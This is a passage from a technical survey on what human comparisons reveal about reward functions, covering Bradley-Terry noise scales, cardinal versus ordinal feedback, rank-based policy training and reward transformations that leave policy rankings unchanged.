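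People hesitate over close calls, change their minds and disagree with one another, and this inconsistency can be informative. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what an unlimited amount of each kind of data would reveal about a reward function. Comparisons with random errors reveal cardinal information that error-free comparisons don't, provided the errors follow a known pattern. Most systems that learn from comparisons assume the pattern that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952.

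### The Bradley-Terry model

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone picks one option over another depends only on the gap between their utilities:

P(B over A) = σ(u(B) − u(A)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Conversely, if B beats A in a fraction p of comparisons, the gap is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

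To fit the model, a learning system adjusts its utilities to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of

−log σ(u(preferred option) − u(rejected option)),

and training minimises the average. Suppose the principal compares A and B 100 times and picks B 73 times. The average loss is 0.69 if the system sets the gap at 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1, and 0.67 at a gap of 2, so it settles near 1. If she picks B all 100 times, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. The gap that the system ends up with then depends on when training stops, or on any penalty for large numbers.

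The model doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from differences between people. It assumes each annotator has fixed biases and would always answer a given comparison the same way, so 73% is the share of annotators who prefer B. One person who picks B 73% of the time would produce the same figure. Pooled data can't distinguish the two cases, but in the first, the annotators have different utilities that someone must find a way to combine.

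The shape of the curve is also an assumption, and it determines which differences in utility count as equal. An older model, Louis Thurstone's from 1927, uses the normal distribution. Suppose B beats A 73.1% of the time and C beats A 98.2% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, C is 4 times as far above A as B is, but in Thurstone's it is only about 3.4 times as far. Sun and colleagues say the Bradley-Terry curve is preferred because it fits the data better and is mathematically convenient.

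The model can also be tested, because it requires the log odds to add up. If B beats A with log odds of 1 and C beats B with log odds of 3, C must beat A with log odds of 4. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when real data break this rule, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the observed frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned gaps then depend partly on which comparisons someone chose to collect.

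A good fit doesn't guarantee that the gaps between scores measure the size of a preference. Developers sometimes build comparisons by drawing the "preferred" response from a good source and the "rejected" one from a bad source. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two draws are independent, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of how many times more often the good source produces it than the bad one does. A response that the good source produces 20% of the time and the bad source 5% of the time scores log 4, or about 1.4, regardless of how much anyone likes it.

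### Gaps in units of noise

Even when the model is right, the comparisons leave two things about the utilities undetermined. The first is the zero point. The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding any constant to all of them changes no prediction. When the options are a language model's responses to a prompt (a user's request), this constant can differ for each prompt, so a response that scores 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

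The other is the unit. The formula above leaves out the noise scale, which says how random a person's choices are for a given gap. With the noise scale τ included, it becomes

P(B over A) = σ((u(B) − u(A))/τ).

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) writes the same model with β = 1/τ. Different gaps give different probabilities, so anyone who knows the noise scale can work out every gap from the choice frequencies. In practice nobody knows the noise scale, and most systems set it to 1.

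| Utilities of A, B, C | Noise scale | B over A | C over B | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 4) | 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| (0, 2, 8) | 1 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| (0, 1, 4) | 1/2 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| (0, 2, 8) | 2 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

With a noise scale of 1, a principal with utilities (0, 1, 4) picks B over A 73% of the time, and one with (0, 2, 8) does so 88% of the time. It looks as if the data can tell them apart. But the second and third rows are identical, so a principal who cares twice as much produces the same data as one who is half as erratic. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, give the general reason. They describe a person's utility by a list of weights w on an output's qualities. If d lists the differences between two outputs, then for any positive number c,

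σ((cw · d)/(cτ)) = σ((w · d)/τ).

Multiplying the weights and the temperature (the noise scale) by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no amount of data can determine their sizes separately.

A system that sets τ to 1 therefore measures utility in units of the principal's inconsistency. One unit is the gap at which she picks the better option 73% of the time. Suppose she picks one option over another 90% of the time when she is rested, and her temperature doubles when she is tired. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, and she now picks that option 75% of the time. The system would halve its estimate of how much she cares, although her preferences are the same. Sen found a similar ambiguity in doubled welfare numbers, which could mean better lives or a smaller unit.

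Changing the unit of utility doesn't change the ratios between utility gaps. If one noise scale applies to all of a principal's comparisons, and the curve relating utility gaps to choice probabilities has the right shape, her choices among riskless outcomes put her utilities on an interval scale without any questions about lotteries. Using these utilities to predict which risks she would take requires a further assumption.

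Shen and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1. If the data give weight-to-temperature ratios of 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the temperature is 1/4. For someone with ratios of 6 and 2, the weights are the same and the temperature is 1/8. This works only if the compared outputs differ in enough ways, since outputs that never differ in brevity provide no direct evidence about its weight. The temperature also has to be free to vary. The method rescales the differences between outputs to be at most 1, so a fixed temperature of 1 would keep every choice probability between about 27% and 73%, even for someone who always makes the same choice.

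In tests with simulated users, the method used each user's estimated weights to combine specialised models into a personal one. With 100 comparisons per user, the personal models beat an equal-weight combination in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. These results are evidence about relative weights, which can be learned from comparisons. The overall size of the weights can't be separated from temperature this way, so the method requires the weights to add up to 1 by convention. Under that rule, the person with ratios of 6 and 2 appears more consistent than the one with 3 and 1, but could equally well care twice as much about both qualities.

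### When the noise varies between prompts

A single noise scale is convenient but hard to believe, since a vague request may leave people guessing about what the user wants, while an arithmetic question has one right answer. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the noise scale differ from prompt to prompt, which statisticians call a *heteroskedastic* model. Choices then identify only the standardised gap, which is the utility gap divided by that prompt's noise scale. A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 10 with a noise scale of 10 both give a 73% chance of choosing the option with higher utility. We can therefore say how many times larger one gap is than another only within a prompt, whereas a single noise scale would let us do so across prompts. As a result, a system can't tell whether an improvement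 on one prompt is worth a loss on another.

Some datasets record how strongly annotators prefer a response, on a scale from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues prove that these ratings can recover the reward's missing unit if each level corresponds to a known threshold in that unit. Suppose annotators judge a gap to be larger than 1 in 88% of cases and larger than 2 in 82%. The log odds are about 2 and 1.5. Raising the threshold by 1 lowers the log odds by 1/2, so the noise scale is 2 and the true gap is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

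This works exactly when the thresholds can't be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. If they can, the fit could absorb the thresholds into the responses' rewards. A prompt with only one comparison between two different responses never meets this condition. In the training data from two public collections of human preferences, none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and only 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3 meet it, leaving aside comparisons of a response with itself. Even for those 12, the theorem assumes we know the log odds, which we can't determine from a handful of labels.

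Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to estimate a scale from features of the prompt, pooling information across all prompts. They don't claim that this recovers the true noise, but on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, a separate reward model judged that a language model trained with the learned scale beat one trained with a constant scale 57.7% of the time.

They also tested whether the stated strengths predict another annotator's answer, using a sample of comparisons from HelpSteer3. For each comparison, they set one annotator's answer aside and kept the case only if all the others agreed on the better response. The remaining annotator agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when the others reported a weak preference, and 100% of the time when the others reported a moderate or strong one. So stated strength carries some information, but it could reflect a larger gap, less noise,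 or both.

### Preferences that are hard to see

Noise need not be random wavering around a gap that the principal has correctly perceived. She may not have noticed the difference at all. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". Two essays of equal quality may split annotators evenly, and so may two pieces of advice of which one contains a serious but subtle error. The Bradley-Terry model treats both as near-ties. Xing's model replaces the gap with

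log odds = default + attention × considered gap.

The considered gap is the difference in value the principal would see after taking in everything relevant. Attention measures how much of that gap affects the principal's choice, and the default covers everything else that affects the choice, such as the order or format of the responses.

Unequal attention can reverse the ranking, whereas equal attention everywhere only changes the unit. Suppose three responses, X, Y and Z, have considered values of 2, 1 and 0. X's advantages are hard to see, but Y's advantage over Z is obvious. People pick X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time, and Y over Z 88% of the time. The majority is right in every pair. But if the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, and we set Z's utility to 0, the Bradley-Terry fit gives Y a higher utility (about 1.11) than X (about 0.98), because Y beats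 Z so often.

More data wouldn't settle the size of a preference, because Xing proves that for any utilities and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. If B beats A 73% of the time, the log odds in B's favour are 1. The considered gap in B's favour may be 1 with attention of 1, or 10 with attention of 0.1. It may also be −1, so that A is better, if attention is 1 and a default of 2 favours B. If there are no defaults, the frequencies show which option is better but not by how much. To identify the considered gaps, we have to assume that attention is constant and defaults are absent, or measure both separately.

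Unequal attention tends to make the log odds stop adding up. Xing looked for this in 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of utilities could reproduce it, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise alone. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the votes mix many people and prompts, which can itself produce cycles, and the result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The result is therefore stronger evidence that no single set of utilities fits the pooled votes than that limited attention is the cause.

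### Response times as a second signal

When choices alone can't separate the utility gap from the noise, decision times may help, because people tend to decide quickly when their preference is strong and slowly when it is weak. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combines choices with decision times to estimate utilities, and finds that the times help most when preferences are strong. This makes sense, because once someone picks the same option nearly every time, their choices provide little information about whether the gap is large or very large. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to neural network reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often correlate with the utility gaps that models learn from choices alone.

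Xing measured how much response time adds to what a choice reveals, using an experiment in which the true gaps were known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the gap's direction and size together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about size, and fell from an average of 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. The experiment also shows that assuming a shared noise scale can be badly wrong, because a given gap affected the log odds six times as much for some participants as for others, even though they all judged the same kind of bars.

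In these judgements of angle, the experimenter could set the gap and check the results against it, which we can't do with preferences. We also need a model to infer the gap from response times. A common one supposes that evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the gap until it reaches a threshold. If we double the rate, the threshold and the random noise together, the choices and times stay the same. To compare gaps between people or prompts, we must therefore assume that one of these quantities is the same across them.

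### Does wavering track importance?

Even if all these problems were solved and a system knew exactly how often a principal would choose each option, it would still need to assume that the preferences she wavers over matter least to her. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a simple counterexample. In one pair of responses, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

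The spelling comparison has a small utility gap but almost no noise, since anyone can see the error. The medical comparison may have a gap thousands of times larger, but if the error is subtle enough for some annotators to miss, they will agree less often than they do on the spelling, and the model will assign the spelling fix the larger gap. Agreement depends on how easy a difference is to see as well as on how much it matters, and either can be high when the other is low.

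Real datasets make the problem worse because they rarely contain frequencies for individual pairs. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the model. In Chatbot Arena, 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. When developers train a reward model, each response typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model has to use the results of responses that its network treats as similar to estimate how often a given response would win. If responses without spelling errors nearly always win, it learns a large gap for spelling, even though no annotator said that spelling was important.

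Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for each improvement. Another is to use von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. Suppose neither response has been corrected yet, and the principal is as likely to choose a 1 in 1,000 chance of the medical fix as a certain spelling fix. If she maximises expected utility, the medical fix is worth 1,000 times as much to her. The noise scale doesn't affect this ratio, because she is equally likely to choose either of two options with the same utility, however erratic she is. The method does require that she has no default leaning towards one of the options and that she can take a 1 in 1,000 chance seriously.

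## Does value learning need cardinal data, or is an order enough?

Training a language model on preferences rarely improves every answer. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out prompts while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that fits a language model to people's comparisons without first building a reward model. The average fit across the prompts improved, but the fit on 27% of them was worse after training than before. Training had made trade-offs between prompts, although the data contained nothing about which prompts mattered more. Whitfill and Slocum argue that no method can make such trade-offs reliably from ordinal data, so developers should also ask people how much better one response is than another.

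### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a principal with preferences over whole language models; Whitfill and Slocum have the developer in mind. No method that learns only from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt can always pick the available model that this principal likes best.

An example with two models and two possible principals shows that knowing which answer a principal prefers on each prompt is not always enough to identify which model they prefer. Suppose the models differ on two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a request for a birthday message. Both principals agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the message and prefers the second. When we ask them to compare answers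 prompt by prompt, they reply identically. A learning method therefore receives the same data from both and picks the same model for both, which is the wrong one for one of the principals.

The proof assumes that people answer without error. As the last section explained, random errors can reveal the size of a preference, but only if we know how the errors arise.

What would be enough to choose correctly? If the principal's preferences over models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, we can write the value of a model as a sum over prompts x and responses y:

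U(model) = Σ P(y given x) × r(x, y).

Here r(x, y) is the value of giving response y to prompt x. A second function r′ represents the same preferences if and only if

r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x), with a greater than 0.

The constant b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but the factor a must be the same for all of them. Adding 10 to the value of every response to one prompt raises every model's value by 10, so it doesn't change which model is better. Doubling the values for one prompt can change that. If the first model gains 3 on the medical question and the second gains 2 on the message, the first is better. Doubling only the message's values turns the 2 into a 4 and makes the second model better.

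This result implies that, in the Bradley-Terry model, an unknown constant for each prompt is harmless, but an unknown noise scale for each prompt is harmful because it leaves each prompt's utilities multiplied by a different unknown factor.

### Willingness to pay

To get gaps comparable across prompts, Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for the most they would pay to receive the better response instead of the worse one. They then fit r so that its gaps match these amounts as closely as possible. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the principal, her answers are the gaps, measured in dollars. With enough answers to cover every prompt and response, the method always picks the best available model.

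Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements. They reported that stating a sum made each comparison take about 6–10% longer. The payments were hypothetical, and some answers used a reference improvement worth 1 instead of money. On a small set of shared examples, the annotators agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so that people could compare them directly. Annotators compared the responses to each prompt, stated what they would pay for the better ones, and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, a cardinal version of DPO that used the payments favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which the cardinal version got 91.7% right and DPO 33.3%. A tie counted as a success for both methods, so these percentages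 imply 12 ties. In the other 36 trials, the cardinal version was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that people's payments predict the trade-offs they make themselves. The two methods also agreed in seven of eight trials, which shows that an order is usually enough in such small cases.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators, and its scores served as the true utilities. DPO learned only which response scored higher, while the cardinal version also learned by how much. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, the cardinal version achieved a 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. No annotator could report gaps this exactly, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit than to a forecast.

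The third experiment trained the same language model on the real payments.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal version |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the annotator preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by another AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, where the better response differs in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
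| The same, where it differs in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The cardinal version did not get more comparisons right overall. It did better on the expensive ones and worse on style, as we would expect if the payments moved effort towards important prompts. But the differences are small, Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for them, and the first row is barely better than guessing. The results also depend on how closely training holds the model to its starting point. When training held it more loosely, the first row became 50.0% against 65.0%, and when training held it more tightly, both methods scored 34.0%.

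### Money as a unit

A dollar means more to a student than to a millionaire. This matters when we pool several people's answers, but it hardly matters for a single principal who states small sums, because changing the value of a dollar multiplies all her differences in utility by the same factor.

Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each annotator's answers by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. They justify the step with their uniqueness theorem, which allows us to multiply r by any positive constant. That works for one annotator, but with five the division uses five different constants, and the theorem only allows the same constant for all of them.

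Suppose Ann's answers have a standard deviation of $1 and Bob's have one of $10. Ann would pay $2 for one improvement, and Bob would pay $10 for another. Bob's improvement is worth five times as much in dollars, but dividing each answer by its annotator's standard deviation makes Ann's count as 2 and Bob's as 1. If Bob is simply richer, the division corrects a distortion. But each training example went to only one annotator, so Bob may have received more of the medical questions and Ann more of the spelling mistakes. In that case, the division removes the difference that the payments were meant to measure. We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

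### Ordinal questions that reveal cardinal information

Some questions with purely ordinal answers reveal the size of a preference. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that alignment needs cardinal feedback, but their theorem rules out only one kind of ordinal question, comparisons between single responses to the same prompt.

One option is to ask the principal which of two whole models she prefers, as the first experiment did. The function r is derived from only an ordering of models, including models that respond at random. A model that corrects a medical error only some of the time is a lottery, like the one at the end of the last section, so the principal can reveal the size of a preference by saying which model she likes better. In practice, though, an annotator might need weeks to decide between two full-sized language models.

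We can also ask the principal to rank the gaps in utility between outcomes. A principal with utilities (0, 1, 4) for A, B and C gains more from moving from B to C than from A to B, while a principal with utilities (0, 3, 4) gains more from moving from A to B. One such answer gives only an inequality, but with a rich enough set of outcomes, a complete ranking of gaps determines utility up to its unit and zero. *ResponseRank* relies on this result, which dates from 1955. The important choice is therefore which options to show the principal, because an annotator who never faces a trade-off between prompts cannot reveal how she would make one.

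### When an order is enough

Sun and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a reward model needs only to get the order right. Their condition, *order consistency*, is that for any two responses with true utilities r₁ and r₂ and learned scores s₁ and s₂,

(s₁ − s₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

The scores can then be any increasing function of the true utilities. Since accurate gaps between scores are unnecessary on this view, Sun and colleagues proposed an ordinary classifier as an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and its log odds serve as the score.

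This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the two arguments concern different tasks. Suppose the worse and better responses to a medical question are worth 0 and 10, and those to a spelling question are worth 11 and 12. Scores of 0, 10, 11 and 111 put the four responses in the same order, so a system that uses them to answer each question separately will pick the better response both times. But a developer who can improve only one of the two answers, and relies on these scores, will choose the spelling answer for a gain of 100, when its true gain is 1 and the medical answer's is 10. Even a perfect order across prompts can't settle that choice, because it doesn't show which gain is larger.

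An order is most clearly enough in *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this task. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores changes nothing about best-of-N. Whatever scores the reward model assigns, the winning response is on average N/(N + 1) of the way up its ranking of everything the language model might have written, which is the 80th percentile for four responses and the 90th for nine.

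Deciding when to stop generating responses takes more information than their order. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses reward values as well as ranks to estimate how much another response is likely to improve the result.

An order also doesn't show whether the best response is any good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry scores provide no reliable threshold for accepting a response, and adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to the training data. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) instead includes an outside option, taking none of the responses, and sets its utility to zero, so a positive score means that a response is better than nothing. Both methods add a fixed point to the order without requiring people to report how much better one response is than another.

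### Training on ranks alone

Training changes a language model's responses to many prompts at once, so here we might expect order to fall short. Yet Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, got better results by throwing the gaps away. They started from a common method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to a prompt and gives each an *advantage*, a number that determines how strongly training promotes or discourages it. GRPO calculates the advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. GOPO replaces this with evenly spaced ranks, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. With G responses in the group,

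advantage = 2 − (rank − 1) × 4/(G − 1).

| Rewards of A, B, C | GRPO's advantages | GOPO's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 4) | (−0.98, −0.39, 1.37) | (−2, 0, 2) |
| (0, 2, 8) | (−0.98, −0.39, 1.37) | (−2, 0, 2) |
| (0, 3, 4) | (−1.37, 0.39, 0.98) | (−2, 0, 2) |

GRPO removes the unit and zero of the rewards but keeps the relative size of the gaps between them, so it makes B more likely in the third row and less likely in the first two. GOPO treats all three rows the same.

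An AI judge compared summaries from 8-billion-parameter models trained with GOPO and GRPO, and GOPO won 52% to 61% of the comparisons at the same stage of training. For chat responses, it won 46% to 59%. GOPO also reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the training of reward models on comparisons, from which the models learn which response is better but not reliably by how much. *G3PO* (2026) has since adopted the same formula for reward models of this kind.

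Some of GOPO's speed may come instead from its larger steps. It takes larger steps because its squared advantages average 1.7 in groups of eight, compared with 1 for GRPO. When Choi and colleagues compared the two methods at equal reward rather than at equal numbers of steps, GOPO won only slightly more than half the time.

The experiment also does not test whether some prompts matter more than others. GRPO divides the reward gaps within each prompt by that prompt's standard deviation, so a medical question with gaps of 100 and a spelling question with gaps of 0.2 come out with advantages of the same size. GRPO would therefore discard the difference between prompts that Whitfill and Slocum want to measure, even if the reward model had learned it perfectly. The comparison with GOPO shows only that the learned gaps *within* a prompt may not be worth keeping.

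Razin and colleagues found that gaps also affect how quickly training works. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that a language model is likely to write, the language model improves slowly, even when the ranking is perfect. They built such a reward model by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order, and compared it with five ordinary ones that ranked the language model's own responses correctly only 59–66% of the time. The language model improved much more slowly with the perfect ranking. Early in training, an ordinary reward model could even work better than the true reward.

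That last result is why this isn't an argument for asking people how strong their preferences are. The ordinary reward models all spread the responses further apart than the true reward did. These wide gaps made training faster even though they were inaccurate. With longer training, the true reward can stop rising or start to fall, because the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes.

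### Grades, lotteries and response times

If the task needs cardinal information, payments are only one way to get it. The easiest way is to ask people how strongly they prefer one option to another. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often collect comparisons on five- or eight-point scales, then reduce the answers to a binary choice before training.

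The grades carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared the same responses in two separate sessions. Those who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better", although the test covered only 75 comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that grades also predict agreement between annotators. But neither result shows that the grades are equally spaced, and nothing makes "much better" a fixed multiple of "slightly better". People may also use only part of a scale. When annotators for *IntelliAsk* (2026) rated research questions from 1 to 5, more than 85% of their ratings were 1 or 5.

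*ResponseRank* compares three signals of preference strength on one dataset of language model responses. The method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce both that ranking and the choices. Using agreement between annotators as the signal raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and response time didn't help. The benchmark tests only whether a reward model picks the better response, so the gain from agreement means the model learned the order better. This is plausible because strength can reveal order indirectly. If A is far better than C but only slightly better than B, then B is better than C, even if nobody has compared B and C directly.

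Lottery questions avoid the problem of spacing. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two kinds, though with language models rather than people. One asks for the highest price worth paying for a gamble with given chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing, and the other asks for a choice between two such gambles. Whitfill and Slocum list lottery choices as future work for human feedback on responses.

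Response times cost almost nothing to collect. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses the evidence model from the last section, with the rate of build-up equal to the utility gap. If we count a choice of the first option as 1 and of the second as −1, and set the threshold to 1, then

utility gap = average choice / average response time.

When the utility gap between two options doubles from 3 to 6, the share of people's choices that go to the better option rises from 99.8% to 99.999%, and their average response time halves from 0.33 to 0.17 units. The change in response time is easy to see, but telling the two gaps apart from choices alone would take thousands of comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same ratio to adapt a reward model to new kinds of people, and proves that choices alone are not always enough to do this.

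The approach can also help when a dataset mixes many anonymous people. Suppose two people prefer X to Y by 1 and a third prefers Y to X by 4. Y has the higher average utility, but in this model X wins about 59% of their choices, because the third person's choice counts no more than anyone else's, however strong the preference behind it. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that response times can recover the average preference even if each person makes only one choice. Their method succeeded on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones.

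To do this, Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold. But a cautious person has a higher one, and so takes longer to decide without caring any less about the decision. The shared threshold gives everyone the same unit, much as dividing by the standard deviation does for payments, but the data don't show that the units match. *ResponseRank* needs a weaker assumption, because it compares response times only within one annotator's answers. It gained nothing from response times, but this may be because the annotators in its dataset also had to grade and justify their choices during the time recorded.

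The table sets out what different tasks require.

| Task | Is an order enough? | What else the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of several responses to one prompt | Yes | Nothing |
| Decide whether the best response is acceptable | Not quite | A fixed point, such as "none of these" |
| Train on groups of responses to the same prompt | Often | Enough spread between scores, which ranks can supply |
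| Decide whether to generate another response | No | The likely size of the improvement, to set against the cost |
| Choose between a safe action and a gamble | No | The relative size of the gaps between outcomes |
| Trade an improvement on one prompt for a loss on another | No | Gaps in the same unit for every prompt |
| Maximise the average utility of several people | No | Gaps in the same unit for every person |

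## Which differences between reward functions change what an AI system does?

A language model that answers one prompt makes a single choice. A robot, or a software agent that works on a task for hours, makes a long series of them, and each choice affects what it can do next. Researchers model this situation as a *Markov decision process*. At every step the system is in some *state* and takes an *action*, which leads to a next state with odds that depend only on the current state and the action. We write R(s, a, s′) for the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The *return* adds up these rewards, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

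return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still rank every policy in the same order by expected return. A system that only seeks a high return then has no reason to act differently under the two functions.

### Three changes that preserve the ranking of policies

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Every policy's value grows by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

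*Potential shaping* comes from the practice of giving a system extra rewards for progress in order to speed up training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. They found that, besides the rescaling familiar from utility theory, we can choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the rewards to

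R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a delivery robot with a discount factor of 0.9 starts at a depot. It can wait, take an incomplete parcel straight to the customer for a reward of 5, or fetch the missing part from a shop and then deliver for a reward of 10. We set the potential to 2 at the depot, 10 at the shop and 0 after delivery.

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
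|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 |
| Depot to shop | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Shop to customer | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Wait at the depot | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 | −0.2 |

The original function pays for deliveries. The shaped one pays most for going to the shop, and nothing for the delivery that follows. But every policy's value has fallen by exactly 2:

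| Policy | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the shop, then deliver | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 7 + 0.9 × 0 = 7 |
| Wait one step, then do the same | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | −0.2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.1 |
| Deliver straight away | 5 | 3 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | −2 |

Shaping adds a state's potential when the robot arrives and subtracts it when the robot leaves. Arriving at the shop adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, and leaving one step later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Only the depot's potential never cancels, because the robot starts there without having arrived.

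Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best, unlike adding a constant to a utility function. It is harmless in a task that never ends, where it is a special case of shaping, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each reward. But the delivery task ends. If the robot gets an extra 3 for every step until it has delivered, going to the shop is worth 14.7 and waiting for ever is worth 30. We can, however, safely add a constant to every complete return. Skalse and colleagues prove that positive affine transformations of the return correspond to scaling the rewards and shaping them with the same potential at every starting state.

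The third change, *S′-redistribution* (named after the symbol for the next state), moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Say the robot's trip from the shop ends at the customer's front door half the time and at a neighbour's house half the time. Rewards of 12 for the door and 8 for the neighbour average 10, and so do 0 for the door and 20 for the neighbour. The two pairs imply opposite preferences about where the parcel should go, but the robot can't influence which house it reaches, so no policy's value changes. Rewards for impossible moves, such as teleporting from the depot to the customer, can be any numbers.

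In a given environment with a given discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Policy values therefore lie on an interval scale, as utilities do in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Under both reward functions in the example, waiting one step before going to the shop lowers the policy's value by 22.5% of the difference in value between the shop policy and immediate delivery.

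A weaker requirement is that two reward functions have the same best policy. If immediate delivery gave a reward of −5 instead of 5, going to the shop would still be best, but waiting forever would now be better than immediate delivery. The ranking of the other policies matters when training stops short of the best policy, as it often does, or when the best option disappears. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to rank C above B. The system correctly goes to A while A is available, but then goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

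### Comparing agents across versions of reinforcement learning

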